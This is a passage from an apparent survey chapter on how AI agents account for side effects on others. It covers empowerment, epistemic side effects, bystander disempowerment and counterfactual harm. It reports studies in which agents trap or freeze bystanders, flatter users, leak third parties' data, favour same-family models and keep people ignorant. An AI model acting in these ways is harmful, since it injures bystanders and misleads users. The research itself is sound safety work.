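- A *policy side effect* is a goal that another agent can no longer reach by its usual routine, even if another way remains.

Counting changed facts requires no model of anyone else, so it is a simple impact penalty. The other two definitions require a list of goals that others might pursue, and a policy side effect also requires their routines. For a list *H* of goals *G* and agents *i*, the score of a plan is

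$$\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\;\mathbb{1}[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G]$$

If each weight *w* is the probability that agent *i* will pursue *G* next, the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to keep the next agent's goal achievable. A designer can also give weight to a goal that nobody is expected to choose, so that agents remain free to choose it.

In the example, a robot truck has to reach a factory on a small grid and spills oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals, which gives a score of 3.

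The truck can also clean up to three squares as it goes. In a better plan, it cleans squares that the animals need, so the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. Only the wood remains out of reach, and the score falls to 1. This plan still has two policy side effects, because the raccoon has to take a new route and the beaver can't use its route to the wood.

Klassen and colleagues find such plans with ordinary planning software by rewriting the problem so that side effects add to a plan's cost. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state and goes through every goal on the list. For each goal, it can either reach the goal using only the animal's own actions, which adds nothing to the cost, or give up on the goal, which adds the goal's weight. It then restores the saved state before the next goal. The direct route costs 3 and the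 cleaning plan costs 1, so a planner that minimises cost chooses the cleaning plan. Klassen and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost solutions of the rewritten problem correspond to the plans with the lowest scores.

The rewritten problem does not penalize the truck's own moves, so the truck would take a detour of any length to protect one goal, as if the caring coefficient were infinite.

The experiments used the wildlife grid and adaptations of three standard planning domains. The table adds up the results for the ten distinct problems, with every weight set to 1. A dash marks a figure that Klassen and colleagues didn't report.

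| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Routines blocked, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching its own goal | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked routines | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising change reduced the number of changed facts by about a third but blocked nearly as many routines as ignoring side effects did. On the wildlife grid, it left all three animal goals blocked. In one of the floor-tile problems, it cut the changed facts from six to two but blocked one of the two listed goals, while the plan that ignored side effects blocked neither. This rare direct comparison of the two remedies shows that a smaller change can do more harm. However, the problems are few and small, and Klassen and colleagues warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each domain.

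The protection also takes extra computing time. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem. For one storage problem, compiling and solving the goal-preserving version took about 17 seconds, and tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones raised this to 102 seconds.

The score measures only what others can do immediately after the plan, and the method assumes that nobody else acts while the truck is driving. The score also does not count any goal missing from the list, so the truck might flood the path to the beaver's lodge with oil to keep a path to the fountain clean.

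### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its future states, so it doesn't need the list. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support people's agency, distinguishes empowerment from a related measure, power, which is the ability to earn reward under many possible objectives.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state *s* over *T* steps as

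$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_T \mid s)} I(A_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A_T; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A_T, s)$$

$A_T$ is a sequence of *T* actions and $S_T$ is the state after the last one. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so it doesn't depend on what the person is likely to do.

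Suppose a person is in one of two adjoining rooms, each with four squares. Their moves always work, and they have enough steps to reach any square that isn't locked away. If the door between the rooms is locked, they can end up in any of four squares, so their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Opening the door raises this to eight squares, or 3 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will unlock the door even if it doesn't know what is in the other room.

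The subtracted term excludes variety that the person doesn't control. If a faulty lift goes to one of two floors at random whichever button they press, their final position has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing which button they pressed doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so their empowerment in the lift is 0.

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the robot's reward, weighted by $c_{emp}$, which works like a caring coefficient. They compared this robot with robots that use inverse planning to infer the person's goal. In the test gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The person can't move the blocks, but the robot can shift them one square at a time. Each row of the table covers 100 random goals per layout, and the average steps leave out failed trials.

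| Robot | Person in a corner: success | Steps | Person in the centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

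With a short and correct list of goals, inferring the person's goal helped them as reliably as raising their empowerment, and faster. With a wrong or very long list, the robot sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then stood beside the block and waited, so the robot learned nothing new and neither of them moved again. A robot that raises empowerment avoids this deadlock by moving the block, because a person next to a block has fewer places to go. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods and using empowerment when inference is unreliable.

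They also tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot's bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot that had no bonus and inferred the goal from the player's recent inputs. Players also reported more control over the lander with the bonus, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

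When Du and colleagues set the weight on the bonus too high, the copilot hovered and wouldn't let the player land. Hovering kept many landing sites within reach, though the player wanted only one, and landing there would have given up the rest.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also object that an abstract measure like empowerment may count features that people don't care about controlling. In the two-room example, opening the door adds 1 bit, while a panel of ten independent light switches in the locked room would add 10 bits, because the switches have 1,024 possible settings. The robot would therefore install the panel rather than open the door, even if the kitchen is on the other side. Nobody would put the panel on a list of skills worth protecting, but a list can also leave out something that matters, such as reaching the kitchen, which empowerment always gives some weight.

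### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' robot needs a simulator to work out where the person could go. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They trained it to maximise the choices of another agent, the leader, using one of three measures:

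- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps if it follows its own policy.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice equals empowerment if each action has only one possible outcome and empowerment is calculated for the leader's own policy instead of maximised over all policies. If outcomes are partly random, entropic choice also counts that randomness, so the faulty lift would score 1 bit.

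In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper held the door open in the first and left the corridor clear in the second. With a short horizon, it could fail to open the door, and it sometimes kept the leader from the apple by blocking the corridor, because the leader would have had fewer squares to choose from in a dead end.

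Du and colleagues' method opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps, but then it blocked the corridor. With a horizon of 1 step it left the corridor free but didn't open the door, and with 12 steps it did neither. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximation mixed the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's actual reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent feedback, because the leader's choices change at every step, while the actual reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches the leader.

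In these games, however, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so the results don't show that a helper could have estimated it by watching the leader. They also didn't compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which needs demonstrations of expert behaviour. The leader can't demonstrate how to use a helper that hasn't yet learned to help. Du and colleagues' gridworld is therefore the clearer comparison with goal inference.

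Immediate choice is lower when a leader is more decided about what to do. A leader that is equally likely to go left or right scores 1 bit, while one that goes left 95% of the time scores about 0.29 bits. In both games, the leader had more immediate choice with a helpful partner than with one that moved at random (55% versus 19% of the maximum in foraging), so the measure did track the leader's success there. But a helper rewarded for increasing immediate choice could still gain by keeping someone undecided.

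### What later work changed

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes, instead of the most influential ones available. This measure, called *effective empowerment*, adds up that influence over the future with discounting, so switches that nobody touches add nothing. An agent can learn it from recorded behaviour without a simulator. The method outperformed earlier ones in harder versions of Du and colleagues' gridworld and also worked in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game.

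The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly across those states. Someone with such goals would care about the light switches as much as the kitchen, so the guarantee doesn't answer the objection about control that nobody wants.

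Measuring empowerment from real behaviour can miss the loss of an option that someone always takes. The mutual information between an action and its results can't exceed the entropy of the action, so a roommate who goes from the hallway to the kitchen every evening has an effective empowerment of 0 bits in the hallway, whether or not the kitchen is locked. The robot would detect the loss of the kitchen only if the roommate's behaviour there varies. Du and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts actions the roommate could take but never does.

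*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The method takes records of people's work, uses a language model to identify the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable, and trains the assistant to supply it. Writing predictable text gives a person little influence over what comes next, so the assistant can write the boilerplate and stop at the next design decision without knowing what the program is for.

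These assistants raise the empowerment of the person they serve, which can come at the expense of people they don't.

### What others know and believe

A person can keep an ability but lose the knowledge needed to use it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) give the example of somebody changing your password, so that you no longer know how to get into your account. This would not be a goal side effect, because typing the new password is a plan that still reaches the goal. Empowerment wouldn't fall either, since it is a maximum over all sequences of keystrokes, including the right one. The change would count only as a policy side effect, because your routine of typing the old password now fails.

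An *epistemic side effect* is a change to what others know or believe that the acting agent's objective didn't specify. Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a robot can destroy knowledge without changing anyone's mind. If it eats the cake in the fridge, you still believe there is cake, but you no longer know it. A robot can also cause ignorance by moving things to unknown places. Even a true belief can do harm. If an assistant tells somebody during a pandemic that the mall is open, they may go there and catch the disease.

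To take such effects into account, Klassen and colleagues modify the reward based on other agents' expected returns. That reward assumed that the value of a state *s* determines how well a person will do. A person who can't see everything acts on what they have observed, so two people in the same state may act differently. The new value function $V(h,s)$ therefore also depends on the person's history *h* of observations and actions. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens when they do it. On finishing in state $s'$, the robot receives

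$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s')\right]$$

where *P* gives the probability of each value function the person might have. Suppose that logging in takes one step, and that somebody with an outdated password needs five more to reset it. Changing the password unseen leaves *h* as it was but lowers $V(h,s')$ from −1 to −6, and the robot shares in the loss. A designer can cap the term at its initial value, as in the decreases-only form.

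Klassen and colleagues tested the reward in a small kitchen with two cupboards. The robot cooks a meal unobserved, and then a person who can't see inside closed cupboards comes in. The table shows how many points the person loses because of what the robot did.

| Situation | No auxiliary reward | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
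| A: person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: spoiled food in a closed cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the robot doesn't know which items the person needs. Without the auxiliary reward, it puts everything in the nearer cupboard. The person would then lose 7 points if they need the dishes and none if they need the utensils, or 3.5 on average. With a caring coefficient of 4.01, the robot counts this as a loss of about 14 points, so it gives up 4 points to put each item back where the person expects it. In D, it walks around the warning sign instead of knocking it over. A robot that assumes the person sees everything knocks the sign over, because someone who could see the water wouldn't need a sign.

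In E, the robot closes a cupboard so that the person doesn't find the food, eat it and fall ill. The robot makes the person better off by keeping them ignorant. The reward has no term for the truth of anyone's beliefs, so it would equally favour a comforting falsehood that raised the person's return. An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, warns of a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting its readers. The method also can't easily represent a person whose goal is to find something out.

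The method needs a distribution over value functions, so it still requires modelling what people want. For the kitchen example, Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand. The workshop version suggests that a robot could instead simulate the person under many possible reward functions, provided it knows what the person can observe and can take the same actions as the person. The 2023 paper suggests asking a language model what somebody would believe in a given situation.

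None of the five situations tests the method against an impact penalty, and a robot with a simple penalty for every difference from the initial state would probably have passed them all. It would have put the dishes and utensils back, left the sign standing and closed the cupboard. People usually believe the world is as they last saw it, so a robot that undoes its changes also keeps their beliefs true. The two methods would differ when the task itself requires a change. For example, if a robot has to replace a stolen password, considering what the owner knows gives it a reason to leave them a note, while the penalty would count the note as another change.

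## Harm to bystanders when an assistant models only its user

A manager has a scheduling assistant that books meeting rooms. The office has few rooms and the manager's plans change often, so the assistant reserves the best times early and keeps them. The manager always has somewhere to meet, but the rest of the team struggles to find a room. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce harm to a *bystander*, someone an assistant affects while serving another person.

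Unlike the salad robot, the scheduling assistant takes another person into account. Its reward depends on how the manager fares but not on the colleagues' difficulties, which it treats as part of the environment. Improving its model of the manager could make things worse for the colleagues. Once the assistant learns that the manager likes to meet on Tuesday mornings, it has a reason to hold several rooms every Tuesday in case one falls through.

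### Bystander disempowerment

Yang and colleagues measure the colleagues' loss with effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's next *H* actions and the state *H* steps later. They add it up over an episode, with discounting:

$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_B^H(s_t;\pi)\right]$$

Here π is the assistant's policy and *B* is the bystander. *Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's total under a reference assistant minus the total under the trained one:

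$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Suppose a colleague is equally likely to choose any free room. If the reference assistant books one of the four rooms, she chooses among three, which is worth $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the trained assistant books three, only one room is left, which is worth 0 bits. The trained assistant has disempowered her by 1.58 bits that day, and the calculation doesn't require knowing why she wanted a room.

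A theorem gives a condition under which the bystander must lose. It concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve from the same state. For each state, take the amount by which the trained assistant is more likely than the reference to choose such an action, and multiply it by the discounted number of visits to that state. The sum over all states is η. If the bystander gains at most $\epsilon_{out}$ from everything else the assistant does, then

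$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{out} \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{ref})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scheduling assistant has ten chances to take a scarce room, after discounting. The trained assistant takes it 70% of the time and the reference 20%, so η is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If each such booking lowers the colleague's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, she loses at least 5 × 0.4 = 2 bits. The assistant also helps the colleague by releasing rooms that the manager no longer needs. If that gives her at most 1.5 bits, the theorem implies that she is worse off overall, but if it could give her 3 bits, the theorem doesn't determine whether she is.

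The inequality doesn't include the user's gain, $\delta_U$. An assistant that blocked the colleague without helping the manager would meet a similar condition, so the theorem doesn't explain why training an assistant to help one person should lead it to harm another.

Taken literally, the definitions can also count a loss twice. Ignoring discounting, suppose the reference assistant would leave the colleague with 5 bits. The trained assistant first frees a large room, and if the reference took over at that point, she would end up with 10 bits. The trained assistant instead takes a trade-off action that leaves her with 7. By the definitions, the first step gains her 2 bits (7 instead of 5) and the second loses her 3 (7 instead of 10). The loss exceeds the gain, so the condition holds, even though she has 2 bits more than under the reference. The first gain should be counted as 5 bits (10 instead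 of 5), before the later loss is subtracted.

### Disempower-Grid

The evidence that this harm occurs in practice comes from *Disempower-Grid*, a set of gridworlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. Boxes and walls restrict where the two people can go. Each person earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. The two rewards are independent, so neither person benefits from the other's failure.

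Yang and colleagues first trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed both policies and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment or choices, without showing it anyone's goal. An earlier version of the paper describes one example layout for each of four kinds of assistant.

| Assistant | What it can do | Result in the example layout |
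|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushes a box into a hallway and shuts the bystander in |
| Push Adjacent | Walk and push boxes, but not pull them | It helps the user less but disempowers the bystander about as much |
| Move Any | Move any box by one square, without a body of its own | It disempowers the bystander even though it can't stand in anyone's way |
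| Move Any and Freeze | Do the same, and stop the bystander from moving for four steps | It learns to freeze the bystander more often as training goes on |

The bystander lost empowerment in all four layouts under each of four training objectives. The last assistant learned to freeze the bystander without being rewarded for it, presumably because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

In the first layout, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. Instead, it pushed the box into the hallway and never pulled it back. It had no reason to avoid the harm this caused.

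Yang and colleagues then used a program to generate environments and found disempowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the condition. Changing the assistant's objective greatly changed the rate, even with the same layouts. Greater capability didn't consistently raise the rate, which suggests that a more capable assistant with the right objective could help the user while harming the bystander less. In the earlier version, they also moved the key and the goals around in the first layout, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

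These percentages are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would cause such harm. Disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one agent can pass through at a time, and the layouts start with the user boxed in, so the assistant has a lot to gain by moving things. The empowerment estimates also come from simulated futures in which people move at random. This avoids the problem with habits, since an exit counts even if the bystander never uses it, but a colleague who never books a room on Tuesdays would still lose empowerment when the Tuesday rooms are gone.

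The bystander's policy also stays fixed, whereas a real colleague might start booking rooms early herself and leave fewer for everyone else.

### The choice of reference assistant

The experiments used an assistant acting at random as the baseline. This differs from having no assistant, because a random one pushes boxes around and can accidentally block or open a hallway.

Suppose the trained scheduler leaves two of the four rooms free, so the colleague has 1 bit of empowerment. She has lost 1 bit compared with an assistant that books nothing, which would leave her 2 bits, but gained 1 bit compared with a random assistant that books three rooms, which would leave her 0. A different reference could therefore move the reported range in either direction, and Yang and colleagues provide only one.

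A third possible reference is an assistant that helps the user equally well while harming the bystander as little as possible. With this reference, all the harm from the box in the hallway would count, because stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. Harm that the assistant couldn't avoid without helping the user less wouldn't count at all, which a designer may or may not want.

### Giving the bystander a weight

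The remedy in the earlier version adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. It removed most of the harm, although Yang and colleagues had not expected it to work well. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. In about half of these, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, to an average of 2.08% above the random baseline. In the rest, the average was 0.59% below the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

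The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because the assistant is there to serve the user. In the original layout, though, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the assistant's help.

The assistant may not need to weight the user and bystander equally to avoid harming the bystander. The later version mentions the objective $J_U + \lambda J_B$, where λ is in effect a caring coefficient for the bystander. When the user loses nothing if the assistant avoids the harm, as in the hallway, any positive λ should be enough in principle. Similarly, the workshop agent returned the key at a very small weight. A small λ would still permit harm that brings the user a large benefit.

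With many bystanders, the assistant would need information about what actions each could take. A scheduling assistant might have this for a team of ten, but a robot in a hospital corridor wouldn't have it for every visitor.

### Can a reachability penalty detect lost influence?

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation miss this kind of harm. Other agents or outside forces may keep a state accessible after the bystander's own actions have stopped mattering. A measure of access would then stay the same even though the bystander's empowerment had fallen.

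They are largely right about these penalties as originally defined, partly for the simpler reason that both penalties measure what the acting agent can do. If the assistant can pull a box back out of the hallway, pushing it in reduces its own access only slightly, because it can undo the push in a few steps. The bystander, however, loses access to the rest of the grid. If the assistant can only push, the box may stay there for good, so the assistant loses access to many states and the penalty would discourage the push. But the same penalty could stop it from freeing the user, if that also required an irreversible push. These predictions come from the formulas, not from experiments.

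The argument is weaker against a penalty that measures reachability from the bystander's position. Suppose a colleague asks for room A or room B, and the assistant ignores her request and tosses a coin. Her influence falls from 1 bit to 0. She can still end up in either room, so a test that only checks whether each room is reachable would miss the loss. Krakovna and colleagues' measure would detect it, because it takes time and probability into account. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of room A is 0.9 when the assistant does as she asks. With the coin toss, it falls to 0.45 if she has one chance, or to about 0.82 if she can keep asking until she gets room A.

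Reachability nearly fails as a measure of a person's lost control when someone else brings about every outcome. If a care robot wheels a patient to the day room and then to the garden every afternoon, whatever he asks for, he reaches both places almost as soon as before. The reachability of the garden falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of the day room doesn't change, but his empowerment is 0 because his requests have no effect.

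### How well off the bystander would have been

A colleague with no meetings this week can lose her choice of rooms without being any worse off. Counterfactual harm measures how an action affects her welfare rather than her options. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases this measure on a standard philosophical account in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

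They compare the agent's action *a* with a default action $\bar a$, such as a placebo or doing nothing. Given the circumstances *x* and the actual outcome *y*, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and *U* is the affected person's utility. The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped.

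In the paper's main example, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. An agent that considers only survival rates can't distinguish the two treatments. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1 harms no one.

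Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the change in expected utility. Two treatments can therefore have the same expected utility but differ in harm. If the first gives 0.3 of benefit and no harm, and the second gives 0.4 of benefit and 0.1 of harm, both raise the chance of survival by 0.3. They subtract λ*h* from the utility, where *h* is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion, so that an agent with any positive λ prefers the first treatment.

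The counterfactual harm formula labels the affected person the user, but a designer could insert a bystander's utility. For example, two schedulers might each leave a colleague without a room in two more weeks out of ten than before. The first takes a room from her in two weeks when she would have had one. The second takes a room from her in three such weeks, but frees one in a week when she would have had none. The expected-return reward treats the two schedulers alike. If a room is worth 1 point, counterfactual harm is 0.2 per week for the first and 0.3 for the second.

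The calculation compares the two actions with chance events held fixed. Krakovna and colleagues' filter did not do this in the case of the person who might knock over a vase. Holding chance fixed requires a causal model of how actions and chance produce outcomes. Survival statistics alone are not enough to build one, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

Another example shows what can go wrong without such a comparison. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies it by 20, which turns a possible $100 loss into a possible $2,000 loss. One that penalises variance never makes the clever trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats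 ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. The variance penalty resembles the impact penalty that gives a robot a reason to take a diner's sushi. An assistant averse to counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials. The dose that maximised the average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting harm aversion to 100 lowered it to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. A small departure from the user's optimum might similarly cause a large drop in harm to a bystander, as the box in the hallway suggests, but nobody has tested this in Disempower-Grid.

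Another theorem covers any objective that depends only on what actually happens, including one learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, some change in the environment will make an agent with such an objective choose an action that does more harm than an alternative with at least as high an expected utility, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment. The result matters only to people who accept this definition of harm, and someone who cares only about expected welfare would see nothing wrong with treatment 2.

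Using a default action as the baseline causes the same problem as using a reference assistant. If assistants in an office normally grab rooms, an assistant that does so causes no harm relative to normal practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead defines harm using a default utility, a fixed level that a person's outcome can fall below. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable except in simple causal models. In an office, somebody would also have to decide how much room space a colleague is entitled to expect.

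### Language-model assistants and third parties

An assistant can affect third parties just by giving its user advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared the answers of 11 language models with human judgments, including on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in all 2,000 posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

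In a second experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and then read a response to it. Those who read a flattering response were 28% less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, than those who read one that agreed with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, and the flattering version reduced their willingness to repair it by 10%. The flattering version's replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality, so training on users' ratings could make the problem worse.

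These experiments measured people's intentions, and nobody contacted the other person in the conflict. Still, they come closest of the measurements here to Yang and colleagues' argument, because a model that pleases its user makes somebody outside the conversation less likely to get an apology. *Who's in Charge?* covers far more conversations, 1.5 million with the assistant Claude, but it measures disempowerment of the users themselves, for example through distorted beliefs. It found a severe risk of disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships.

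Agents that take actions can harm bystanders more directly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a constructed test in a simulated shop where two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account and leaked their data. Showing the agents every match reduced both problems, although even a masked list revealed the other customer's street. A search that checked the street the user gave prevented both harms, as long as the user told the truth. With that search, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched. The agents needed better information about who was affected, which a higher caring coefficient wouldn't have given them.

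*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that when language-model agents did each other favours on tasks designed with a trap, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. As with the box in the hallway, it seems the agents could have helped without causing most of the harm.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on everyday hazards, such as allergies, medication interactions and child safety. An agent can recognise each hazard only by combining two facts that look harmless separately. According to the title, agents know the harm and "Commit It Anyway". Some of these hazards would harm the user and others would harm somebody else, so the benchmark is only partly about bystanders. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring a caring coefficient. An agent in a game has to use fuel to avoid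 killing animals that its instructions never mention, so the amount of fuel it will use shows how much weight it gives the animals.

Negotiation is a mixed case, because the other side can refuse a bad deal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents lose predictably to people with stronger ones. But in the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable model produced more balanced deals. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 earned an expected $2,059, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $2,782, even after allowing for its failed and irrational deals. The more capable buyer therefore benefited the seller at its own deployer's expense.

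Agents can also sacrifice too much of their user's interest for others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models shared a computing cluster's job queue with other AI agents. Some models gave up their places to other agents, which delayed their own jobs. The models' consideration for another agent depended on how the researchers labelled it and described its role. Claude and Gemini models showed more consideration to models from their own family. If the manager's assistant behaved this way when booking meeting rooms, colleagues who used the same brand of assistant might get the rooms first.

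## When the model of the others is wrong, and what an impact penalty still catches

The scheduling assistant harmed the manager's colleagues because its reward had no term for them. A designer who tries to include everyone can still forget someone or be wrong about what they want. An impact penalty doesn't rely on a list of people or their preferences, so it can't make either mistake. But the best-known impact penalties measure the acting agent's own abilities, so they penalize harm to a forgotten person only if it also limits the agent.

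### Four harms in one house

| Harmed person | The harm also limits the robot | The harm barely limits the robot |
|---|---|---|
| In the robot's model | Food spoils in an open fridge: both remedies prevent it | Peanut residue and a resident with an allergy: only the model of others prevents it |
| Missing from the model | A neighbour's vase breaks: only the impact penalty prevents it | Peanut residue and a guest with an allergy: neither prevents it |

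For example, suppose the robot loses a point per step, and the penalty is relative reachability with a weight of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, counted once at the end. A neighbour has left a vase in the hallway, and the robot can save two steps by knocking it over. The residents' value functions don't include the vase, so a reward based on them gives the robot no reason to walk around it. But if the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the state where the vase is intact. With two states, "intact" and "broken", the average loss of reachability is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so the penalty is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. The shortcut saves only 2 points, so the robot walks around the vase.

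Peanut residue hardly affects the same penalty. The robot can disinfect the kitchen in two steps, so the reachability of a safe kitchen falls only from 1 to 0.99², or about 0.98. The average loss is about 0.01, which takes away 0.1 points, while disinfecting would take away 2. A model that includes the resident's allergy gives the robot a reason to disinfect anyway, but the robot has no such reason for an allergic guest whom the designer didn't expect.

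The penalty prevents the harm in the fridge example only if it covers a long enough period to include the food spoiling, because the food is still fresh when the robot leaves.

The kitchen experiments demonstrated the listed-allergy case. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't test a model that leaves somebody out, so the cases with a missing person follow only from the formulas.

A cruder penalty that counts every changed fact could protect the guest if "residue on the counter" is one of the facts, but it would penalize a wiped counter as much as a contaminated one.

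A wrong entry in the model can also do more harm than a missing one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate distribution may fail to accommodate others or lead to behaviour that harms them. Suppose the model contains a short cook but omits a visiting toddler. The robot moves the knives from the top shelf to a low one to make them easier for the cook to reach, which also puts them within the toddler's reach. With an impact penalty alone, the robot would have had no reason to move them.

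### A probability of zero

The worst-case form takes the lowest value only among the value functions that the designer gave a probability above zero, so it doesn't protect against any danger the designer wrongly ruled out.

In the earlier peanut example, the worst-case form makes the robot disinfect the kitchen even if the designer puts the chance of an allergy at one in a million. If the designer rounds that chance down to zero, cleaning gives the robot a total of −6 and disinfecting gives −7, so it only cleans and the cook with the allergy is left unprotected. The expected form wouldn't have protected the cook at either probability, because both are far below its threshold.

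Giving every imaginable person a tiny probability doesn't solve the problem, because it makes it more likely that the minimum for every choice will come from someone the robot can't help.

Relative reachability avoids this mistake because it weights every state in the robot's description of the world equally. But if that description omits peanut residue, it represents a safe kitchen and a contaminated one as the same state, and neither remedy can distinguish them.

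### People who don't stay as modelled

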